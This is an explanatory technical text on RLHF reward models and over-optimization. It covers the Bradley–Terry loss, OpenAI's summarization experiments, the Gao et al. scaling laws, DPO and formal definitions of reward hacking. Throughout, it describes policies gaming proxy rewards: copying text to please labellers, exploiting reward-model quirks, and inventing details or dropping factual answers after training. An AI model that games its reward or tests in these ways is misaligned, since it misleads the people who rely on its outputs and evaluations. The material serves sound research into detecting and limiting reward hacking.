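Writing each strength as e^r lets the score r be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) then gives

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores is therefore the log-odds that a labeller prefers the first text.

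Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product of those probabilities into a sum, so the loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

The derivative of this loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(gap)). The last column of the table gives the derivative's size, which is how strongly the comparison pushes the two scores apart.

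| Score of chosen text minus score of rejected text | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Comparisons that the model already predicts well hardly change it, while surprising ones change it a lot.

Scores of 2 and 1 give the same 73% as scores of 102 and 101, because only the gap enters the formula. The training data therefore can't determine where zero lies, and two equally good reward models may differ by a large constant. In theory that constant has no effect on the best policy, but in practice the critic has to learn it, and the effect of any fixed bonus or penalty depends on where zero is. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's texts. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the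 human-written summaries in the dataset averaged 0. On that scale, the predicted chance that labellers prefer a summary with a score of 1 to an average-scoring human one is 73%.

The model assumes that one number per text explains all choices. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, it predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. It also treats disagreement between people as noise. If half of the labellers always prefer a formal summary and the other half always prefer a chatty one, the best-fitting gap between the two summaries' numbers is 0, the same as if no labeller had a preference.

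Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four texts at a time, since most of the effort goes into reading the prompt. The probability that a labeller picks text b is e^r(b) divided by the sum of e^r over all four texts. With two texts, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Reading the score at the last token

The reward model is a language model with an extra layer that turns the network's internal activations at a given position into a single number. The network processes text from left to right, so the program reads this number at the final position, the only one with access to the whole text. Because the network starts as a trained language model, it can already process language, and the comparisons only have to teach it what people prefer.

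The layer can also produce a number at every other position, but training never compares those numbers with human choices. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the summarization system with open models and, in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), printed the numbers for one Reddit summary. The number is −4.87 at the first token and −7.04 at the fifth, rises to 0.24 at the closing question mark, and ends at 0.65 on the end token, the marker a model uses to finish a text. Only the 0.65 is the summary's score. The rise before it doesn't mean that the summary improved, because the earlier numbers were never trained.

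### Continuing stories with 5,000 choices

For their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. It received 32 to 64 tokens from a novel and wrote 24 more. Labellers hired through Scale AI chose the most "positive and happy" continuation in one experiment and the most "vividly descriptive" in another.

With 5,000 human choices, the trained model beat the original GPT-2 in 88% of comparisons on happiness and 86% on descriptiveness, by majority vote of three labellers. Using 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. Collecting new choices on the policy's latest texts during training didn't help either.

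The researchers also trained a policy on the log-odds from a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon product reviews. Labellers preferred the policy trained on human choices to this one in 77% of comparisons. Both rewards were meant to encourage positive sentiment, but cheerful passages in novels have little in common with positive product reviews. The human choices avoided this mismatch because people were asked about the actual task.

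### The summarizer that learned to copy

The same method gave odder results on summaries. The policy summarized Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail in up to 75 tokens, and the reward model learned from 60,000 choices for each dataset. These are its win rates in contests judged by majority vote:

| Opponent | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human summaries | 97% | 80% |
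| The human summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The summarizer trained by Ziegler and colleagues beat human-written summaries 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the post, which is suspicious. They found that it mostly copied. On Reddit, 71% of its sentences came straight from the source, and on news, 98% did. It did choose which sentences to copy. On Reddit it copied the post's first three words 28% of the time overall, but only 0.2% when the post began with a greeting or something like "so". The original GPT-2 hardly ever copied such openings either, so the tendency to skip them may not come from the reward.

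The researchers told labellers to reject summaries with information that wasn't in the text, but didn't mention copying. GPT-2 already copied sentences sometimes, and because copied sentences are usually true, labellers chose them and training made the model copy more. The researchers then checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset for accuracy. For the model that copied, 26 were accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for the fine-tuned model, which paraphrased. A model fine-tuned before reinforcement learning copied much less, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate.

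That explains why labellers chose copied text over a bad paraphrase, but not why they chose it over human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked mainly for copying, because that is quick to check. The choices came in continuously during training, which made quality control harder, and nobody caught the problem in time. According to the paper's appendix, two labellers picked the same Reddit summary out of four 46% of the time, a labeller and a researcher 38%, and two researchers 61%. Guessing would give 25%. The main text instead gives 46% as the agreement between labellers and researchers. If the appendix is right, the labellers shared a standard that differed from the researchers'.

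Later evidence partly supports the labellers' judgement on news. Stiennon and colleagues also found that labellers preferred the first three sentences to the human summaries. They examined 20 news articles where this preference was strong, and found that the human summary left out a key point in 13 and contained information that wasn't in the article in 10. The human summaries were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had seen the headline. On Reddit, however, copying did badly with Stiennon and colleagues' better-trained labellers, so the earlier labellers' preference for it there probably did come from the labelling.

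The reward model worked in this case, since it predicted the labellers' choices well enough for them to prefer the policy's outputs. But the labellers' choices did not match what the researchers wanted, and a more accurate reward model would only have reproduced that mismatch more closely.

### The sign error

One night a bug gave Ziegler and colleagues a policy trained for the opposite of what they wanted. Training normally maximizes r − β·KL. If a program reverses the sign of this whole expression, it maximizes −r + β·KL, which pays the policy for moving away from ordinary language and usually ends in gibberish. Here the same bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty as well, which put that term right again. The policy therefore maximized

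−r − β·KL

and its ideal version is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(−r(y)/β). That is fluent text of the kind that labellers liked least.

Labellers for the happiness task had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it. The policy soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting labellers stop a run, as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can do by pulling a cord.

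Both the reward model and the KL penalty worked as designed during this run. The penalty helps keep text fluent, including when the text is harmful.

### Reddit summaries with closer supervision

Stiennon and colleagues first changed how they collected labels. They collected labellers' choices in large batches between training runs, which left time to check them. New labellers went through paid training, got explanations when they disagreed with the researchers, and could ask questions in a shared chat room. Before seeing a post, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeller then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence. The researchers paid labellers by the hour and dismissed those who performed worst.

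On a subset of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). These rates are about equal, so much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from the task itself. In one part of the data, the majority vote of three labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. The researchers still mostly collected one label per comparison, so that they could cover more comparisons with the same labour.

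The dataset had 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens by its original writer. More than half came from a forum about relationships. The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons and trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, built like GPT-3. Each policy started from a model fine-tuned on the human summaries. The researchers then trained it with PPO for a million summaries, with β = 0.05 and a critic in a separate network. This took about 320 GPU-days for the larger model.

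Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was fine-tuned without reinforcement learning. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 65% of the time, after a correction for the summaries' greater length that lowered the figure by about five points. When labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7, they gave a 7 to 45% of this policy's summaries and 23% of the human ones. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news.

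About 46% of the word pairs in the reward-trained model's summaries appeared in the same order in the post, compared with 49% for the fine-tuned model of the same size, so it copied no more than before. The researchers couldn't afford to test whether labellers would have helped as much by spending their thousands of hours writing excellent summaries for ordinary fine-tuning, so the gains may come partly from the extra human effort.

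### What the reward model had learned

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward models directly. When a person made a small edit to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people described in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. ROUGE, by comparison, is largely insensitive even to sentence order.

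The reward models did badly on other tests. The researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose writers aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the human summaries. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about two-thirds of the time. Most of the training posts came from forums where people do ask for advice, so a closing question had probably been a sign of a good summary in the training data. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake, but 42% of the time it scored a post's title written twice above the same title written once. It also gave too much credit for length, a problem that later work studied in more detail.

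The larger reward model agreed with labellers less often as the policy improved. Agreement was 71% on summaries from the smaller fine-tuned model and 62% on summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter policy after reinforcement learning. Labellers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time on the latter summaries, presumably because these were more alike in quality. ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell to 50%, no better than chance.

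### Pushing the reward too far

As with the log-odds reward for film reviews, modest preferences can produce very large changes in the ideal policy. A score gap of 1 means that 73% of labellers prefer the higher-scoring summary. At β = 0.05, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of writing that summary over the other by e^20, or nearly 500 million. PPO gets nowhere near this optimum, but a longer or less restrained run would move further in this direction.

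Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier reward model at a range of β values and asked labellers to compare the results with human summaries. Lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then 0.05 raised the KL divergence from 3.8 to 9.4 and then 19. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse while their predicted quality kept rising. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

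The most extreme policy reached a KL divergence of about 250 from the fine-tuned model. For a 48-token summary, that is about 5.2 per token, so the policy typically gave each token it wrote around 180 times the probability the fine-tuned model would have. The researchers describe its summaries as long, poor and idiosyncratic, though they still conveyed the rough gist of the post. The reward model had been trained on ordinary summaries, so it had no basis for judging these.

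One remedy was to have people compare the new kinds of text. The final reward model's training data included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from the two policies trained against the previous reward model that had KL divergences of 9.4 and 19. Pang and colleagues later listed the same remedy for their classifiers.

### A failed attempt with folk tunes

The method proved difficult outside OpenAI. The writer Gwern Branwen adapted Ziegler and colleagues' published code to poetry and to folk tunes in ABC notation, which writes music as text. The essay *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* reports about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds of training between November 2019 and January 2020. In a blind test, the trained model's pieces won 93 of 210 comparisons against the untrained model's, or 44% (the essay gives 46%). If the two models were equally good, the expected number of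 wins would be 105, with a standard deviation of about seven, so the test found no improvement.

Branwen mainly suspected that 7,400 ratings were too few, and he noted that the reward model seemed inaccurate and easy to fool. Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks had needed only 5,000, but those continuations were 24 tokens long and raters judged them on a simple question. The tunes had up to 256 tokens, and each rating depended on whether the whole piece was good. Poor settings could also have been the cause.

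OpenAI's code also gave a fixed score of −1 to any text without a full stop in the right place, because labellers in the style tasks had seen only continuations that ended in one. ABC tunes rarely contain full stops, so every tune scored −1 and the policy had nothing to learn from until Branwen found the rule and removed it.

Huang and colleagues had more success with OpenAI's own task. They used open Pythia models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters and ran each size with four random seeds. As at OpenAI, larger models produced better summaries, and the two larger sizes beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released, though GPT-3.5, rather than trained labellers, judged the summaries. Their paper lists more than 20 implementation details, many of them absent from the original description, which helps to explain why a single person had struggled four years earlier.

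### Texts that never reach an end token

One of those details is the handling of unfinished texts. The program stops the policy at a maximum length. If the policy hasn't written an end token by then, the last position holds an ordinary word, and the reward model's output there is one of the untrained outputs described above. Huang and colleagues found that these outputs are almost always negative, but training doesn't guarantee this. PPO therefore replaces the output with a fixed penalty.

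The size of the penalty depends on where the scale has its zero. Suppose the penalty is a score of −1 and the policy's finished summaries of a difficult post average −2. Running past the limit then scores better than finishing, so training will encourage it. If all finished summaries score above −1, the penalty discourages running past the limit, as intended. With Ziegler and colleagues' scaling, −1 is one standard deviation below the average score of the original model's texts. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one text in six scores below −1, so their similar rule for missing full stops was not always a punishment.

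A penalty is also useless if the policy never finishes a text, because every sample then gets the same score, as with the strings of digits in the 20-character experiment. Huang and colleagues warn that padding is a common cause. Texts in a batch have to be equally long, so programs pad the short ones, and many use the end token as padding. Fine-tuning ignores padding, so if the program doesn't distinguish it from the real end tokens, those are ignored too and the model never learns to stop. Their solution is a separate padding token.

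### Which words earned the score?

A common objection to giving a whole text a single score is that the critic has to estimate which tokens contributed to that score. Two papers from 2025 train reward models that score smaller units, though people still compare only whole texts.

*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang et al., 2025) divides a text into short segments. A new segment starts wherever the language model is especially uncertain about the next token, since the rest of a phrase is usually easier to predict than its beginning. The reward model scores each segment, and the average of the scores goes into the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model has to learn which kinds of segment tend to appear in preferred texts to give those texts a higher average. In PPO, the tokens of a segment share its reward equally.

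The starting model was Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters. GPT-4-class models judged its answers against those of a reference system, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

| Unit that receives a reward | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 18.89 | 25.1 |
| Whole text | 27.05 | 31.3 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.8 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.0 |
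| Token | 27.82 | 27.2 |

Giving each text a single score raised the AlpacaEval result by about eight points, and scoring segments instead added four more. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, scoring segments again added about four points on AlpacaEval, and nearly twelve on Arena-Hard.

The advantage seems to come from where the rewards are placed rather than from better judgment of the whole text. When Yin and colleagues averaged the segment scores into a single reward at the end, the AlpacaEval score fell back to 27.15. When they used an ordinary reward model to score segments, it fell to 14.39, below the untrained model. This is not surprising, because an ordinary reward model isn't trained to score unfinished text.

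However, the method depends on adjusting each segment's score for its position in the text, because typical scores vary with position. Without that adjustment, AlpacaEval results were between 17 and 21, well below those of the plain single score.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, score sentences instead. The reward for sentence i is the reading at its end minus the reading at the end of the sentence before it, R_i − R_(i−1). Adding these up for a text of n sentences gives

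(R_1 − R_0) + (R_2 − R_1) + … + (R_n − R_(n−1)) = R_n − R_0

R_0 depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the loss compares two answers to the same prompt. This leaves R_n, the ordinary score for a whole text. With equal weights, the method would therefore learn nothing about individual sentences. Qiu and colleagues let the network learn a different weight for each sentence.

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, this model was 2.7 points more accurate on average than a whole-text model, and 7.1 points more accurate on reasoning. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 with different rewards and compared each resulting policy with the starting model on AlpacaEval. After a correction for length, the policy trained with sentence rewards won 71.5% of contests, the one trained with a single score per text won 59.7%,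 and the one trained with sentence scores combined into a single final reward won 63.4%. For this model, both the better reward model and the placement of the rewards seem to have helped. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the placement made no difference to the AlpacaEval win rate. On Arena-Hard, token-level rewards did slightly better than sentence rewards for the larger model (63.8% against 63.0%), despite the paper's claim of "absolute superiority".

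The two papers disagree about whether sentence-level rewards help, with Yin and colleagues finding no general improvement. Differences in method could explain this. Yin and colleagues split texts at punctuation marks, including commas and colons, and averaged the scores, while Qiu and colleagues used a trained model to find sentence boundaries and learned the weights. Qiu and colleagues got worse results when they dropped the weights or the subtraction. Both papers rely on language-model judges and models of at most 8 billion parameters, and their main results have no error bars. Finer rewards can help, but a single score is a stronger baseline than the objection suggests.

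### From summaries to assistants

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) extended the method to the varied requests people make of an assistant. Labellers wrote example answers for fine-tuning and ranked the model's answers. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then used PPO to train the policy on the reward model's scores. ChatGPT followed later that year and used the same kind of training.

The reward model later became optional. The formula for the ideal policy, π⋆ = π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z, can be solved for the reward:

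r(y) = β·log( π⋆(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β·log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, so the last term cancels. A trainer can put the remaining expression into the loss and adjust the policy directly, without a separate reward model or any sampling. This method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Huang and colleagues describe as more accessible than PPO because it uses less memory and computing time. However, DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while a reward model can score new outputs from the policy.

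In 2025, Qiu and colleagues still described reward models with a single numerical output as widely used. In 2026, these models are one of several sources of reward. Programs can check a sum or run code, and language models can evaluate an answer against written criteria. Preference models remain useful for qualities such as tone and clarity, which people can recognize when comparing answers but would struggle to turn into a test.

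## Measuring over-optimization against a known true reward

Stiennon and colleagues used human comparisons to discover that their summaries were getting worse, so every point on their curve required new human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large reward model whose score is defined as the true reward. Scoring a text then takes little compute and no new human labels, so the experiment can cover many reward models and very strong optimization.

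### A reward model in the role of the human

The "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, where it was trained on human comparisons. The experimenters used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of the labels for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded its proxy and gold scores. They scaled the gold score to have variance 1 and an average of 0 for the original policy.

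Gao and colleagues optimized with PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs, and with best-of-n sampling, which does not train the policy. Best-of-n sampling samples n answers from the policy, scores them with the proxy, and returns the one with the highest score.

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy depends only on n. Let u be the share of the policy's texts that score lower than text y. For the program to return y, one of the n samples has to be y and the other n − 1 have to score lower, so its probability changes from π(y) to about n·u^(n − 1)·π(y). Among the returned texts, u has density n·u^(n − 1) between 0 and 1, and the average of log u is −1/n. Therefore

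KL = E[ log(n·u^(n − 1)) ] = log n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a divergence of 0.19 for n = 2, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The derivation assumes that no two samples tie, but real samples can tie or repeat, which lowers the divergence. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the formula as an upper bound.

Since u^(n − 1) is at most 1, best-of-n can't make any text more than n times as likely as before, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have. For example, a text that the policy writes once in a million tries appears at most once in a thousand tries under best-of-1,000.

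### The two curves

The fitted curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence. This is a natural scale, because the highest of n draws from a bell curve grows roughly as √(2·log n), and log n is close to the KL divergence of best-of-n. The gold score R follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

The numbers α and β are fitted separately for each method and reward model. Here β describes how quickly the gains turn into losses, and it is unrelated to the KL weight, which is also written β.

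Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

The gold score peaks where its slope with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper calls α/(2β) the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance at the maximum.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β·log d − β, so the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of β times that distance.

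The paper shows the fitted values only in graphs, so the following example uses invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.16 for best-of-n, and α = 0.45 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.78 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
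| 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 1.04 |
| 55 | – | – | 1.11 (peak) |
| 403 | – | – | 0 |

Best-of-n gets most of its benefit at small n. Going far past its peak true reward takes too many samples to happen by accident, whereas a reinforcement learning run passes its peak if training continues long enough.

In the real curves, reinforcement learning also used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same result. Best-of-n always samples from the original policy, while each PPO step starts from the policy produced by the previous step. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

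### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave better results. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the proxy's size, while β fell steadily. β is in the exponent of the formula for the peak's position, so a small decrease has a large effect. In the example, lowering β from 0.15 to 0.12 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 245 and raises the true reward at the peak from 1.11 to 1.88.

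More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Reusing the same data helped much less than adding new data. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons lowered the test loss from 0.686 to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 lowered it to 0.655 (guessing gives 0.693).

In a comparison of only two policy sizes, size had little effect on over-optimization. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more.

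Adding a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence but left its gold score unchanged. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which stopping the run early would also have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Noise and unfamiliar texts

Part of the gap between the two scores comes from ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score X plus an independent error Z, both following bell curves with mean 0. Among texts with proxy score s, the average gold score is

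s·Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy is real. Noise of this kind makes the proxy overstate gains, but it never makes the gold score fall, because the real fraction of each gain is always positive. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed fall mainly to texts unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a feature that correlated with quality in the training data may no longer do so in more extreme texts, while the proxy still rewards it.

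### What a synthetic judge can't show

The gold model is only a stand-in for people. The experiment can't reveal mistakes that the gold model shares with a proxy, because it uses the gold model's score as the measure of quality. The proxy and gold models were both built like GPT-3, so they likely share some mistakes.

One question in the paper asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 returned the correct answer, "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which scored much higher on the proxy (0.90) but lower on the gold model (−0.34). This is ordinary over-optimization. However, best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. The "true" reward is plainly wrong here, though a single question proves little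 about the average curves.

Later gold models have similar limits. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses an 8-billion-parameter gold model that is 75.2% accurate on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues add that human labels can differ from what people really want, and that their own models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They advise caution in applying the curves to systems that could.

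### Do the curves hold for newer models?

Two papers from autumn 2026 repeat parts of the experiment with current open models. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty weight of 0.005 to train policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies of the same size. The gold score was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off, declining very slightly if at all. By the end, 41% to 66% of the proxy gain was not matched in the gold score. A run with a weight of 0.001 showed some decline, and the researchers credit the penalty with preventing a larger one. That agrees with the earlier finding that a penalty makes the policy settle sooner.

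A policy can get seriously worse in some respects while its gold score stays level. Wang and colleagues also asked their models factual questions and questions about things that don't exist, such as made-up laws and novels. The original Llama policy answered 35% of the factual questions correctly. After training against a Llama proxy, it answered 2% correctly and left 98% unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Policies trained against a Qwen proxy instead invented details about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. The gold average didn't reflect these changes because its prompts rarely contained such questions.

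Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of the amount of data, for which the 2022 paper had found no clean formula. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score reachable by optimizing against a proxy grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises from 2.5 to 3.6, and another rise of the same size would take more than a billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fits about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns.

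Aouad and colleagues' theory also implies that the KL divergence a trainer allows should grow with log M. Allowing less wastes information in the comparisons, and allowing more risks over-optimization. However, they only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, so reinforcement learning might not follow the same law. The theory also assumes that rewards follow a bell curve, but the gold scores they plotted for four prompts were all somewhat skewed.

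### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss, which becomes

loss = −log σ( β·log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β·log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) )

where y_w is the answer that people chose, y_l is the one they rejected, and β is the KL weight again. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. As in the training of a reward model, pairs already ranked correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Without this weighting, the model can degenerate.

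In the main controlled test of DPO, GPT-2-large continued the openings of IMDB film reviews. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and also picked the better continuation in each training pair. Across 22 runs of several methods, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. Because that version of PPO was trained on the true reward, its lower reward must come from worse optimization. The test is therefore good evidence that DPO optimizes efficiently, but it provides little evidence of how DPO behaves when the comparisons are an imperfect guide to the true reward.

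With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's beat them 57% of the time. The paper's closing discussion leaves open whether a slight decline in the dialogue results late in training was over-optimization.

A year later, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO does over-optimize. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons, using seven KL weights and three losses. As the KL divergence grew, GPT-4's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. With a low KL weight, the models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately.

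Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the results show a rise and fall but don't determine its exact shape. GPT-4's judgments are also only a stand-in for a true reward.

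IPO, one of the alternative losses, led to less over-optimization. DPO's loss always falls a little further when the gap between the two answers widens. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap and rises beyond it, so it doesn't push the policy to keep widening the gap. The largest model showed little or no over-optimization with IPO.

Over-optimization can happen without a reward model because comparisons cover only a tiny part of all possible texts, and the loss doesn't determine how probable the rest should be. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C, that are equally likely under the reference model. If one labeller prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally probable. A policy that gives A and B 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.5% each and gives 99% to C, which nobody has judged. In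 a small simulation, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three losses moved probability to texts outside the data. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, scores the texts that the policy currently writes, even if the score is wrong.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimize?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if changing the policy to raise the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that hardly any proxy meets this condition if every possible policy is allowed, including policies that choose at random. Apart from cases with constant rewards, which give a policy nothing to optimize, only proxies that rank all policies in the same order as the true reward meet it.

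Even a proxy that ranks every text correctly can give a worse policy a higher score. For example, three texts might have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always writes the middle text scores 1 on both. A policy that writes the best text 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time scores 1.2 on the proxy but only 0.8 on the true reward. This happens because expected reward depends on the distances between scores as well as their order, and the proxy doubles the distance between the middle and best texts.

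The example also shows how strict the definition is. Maximizing this proxy in training would produce the best text every time. Best-of-n would also always pick the best sample, because it uses only the order of the scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but more optimization does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis in which the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy's errors.

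Skalse and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't apply to policies that never choose at random, or to a finite list of policies. Language models are much closer to the case where it does apply, because they normally sample their words and training can adjust their probabilities almost continuously. The theorem shows that a harmful step exists somewhere, but a training run visits only a few of the possible policies and may never take that step.

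*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that is easier to apply. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the original policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimization leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. In the best-of-n example, hacking would begin only beyond a KL divergence of 25, where the gold score falls below zero, although the score starts to fall at 6.25. The policies that stopped answering factual questions wouldn't count as hacking, because their average gold score was still above its starting value.

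### Rare, enormous errors

A KL penalty discourages texts that are rare under the reference model, so it can protect against a proxy that overrates a few of them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this protection depends on how quickly large errors become less likely as their size increases. An error distribution is light-tailed if the chance of an error above t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly.

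Suppose the policy behaves normally 99.9% of the time and, in the other 0.1%, writes a text that the proxy overrates by at least a million points. This raises the average proxy reward by about 1,000. If a fraction q of the original policy's texts are overrated by that much, the new policy's KL divergence from the original is at most 0.001·log(1/q).

With a heavy tail where the chance of an error above t is 1/t², q is 10^−12 and the divergence is at most 0.028, so no reasonable KL weight would make the penalty outweigh a gain of 1,000. With a light tail where the chance is e^−t, the divergence is about 1,000 and grows in step with the gain. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the policy's outputs in the heavy-tailed case are almost exactly as good as before, despite the huge reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good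 one when it becomes a target. They showed that with light-tailed errors, the best policy's true quality keeps improving without limit as the penalty weakens.

Real training doesn't fit these assumptions closely. There are finitely many texts of a given length, so a reward model's errors have a maximum, and only the range of errors that the policy can reach matters. The policy also has to find the overrated texts, and PPO won't sample one that turns up once in 10^12 tries unless something leads it there gradually. Kwa and colleagues used an optimization program to search for texts that reward models score highly, and their results were consistent with light tails. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy tails, since these are common elsewhere.

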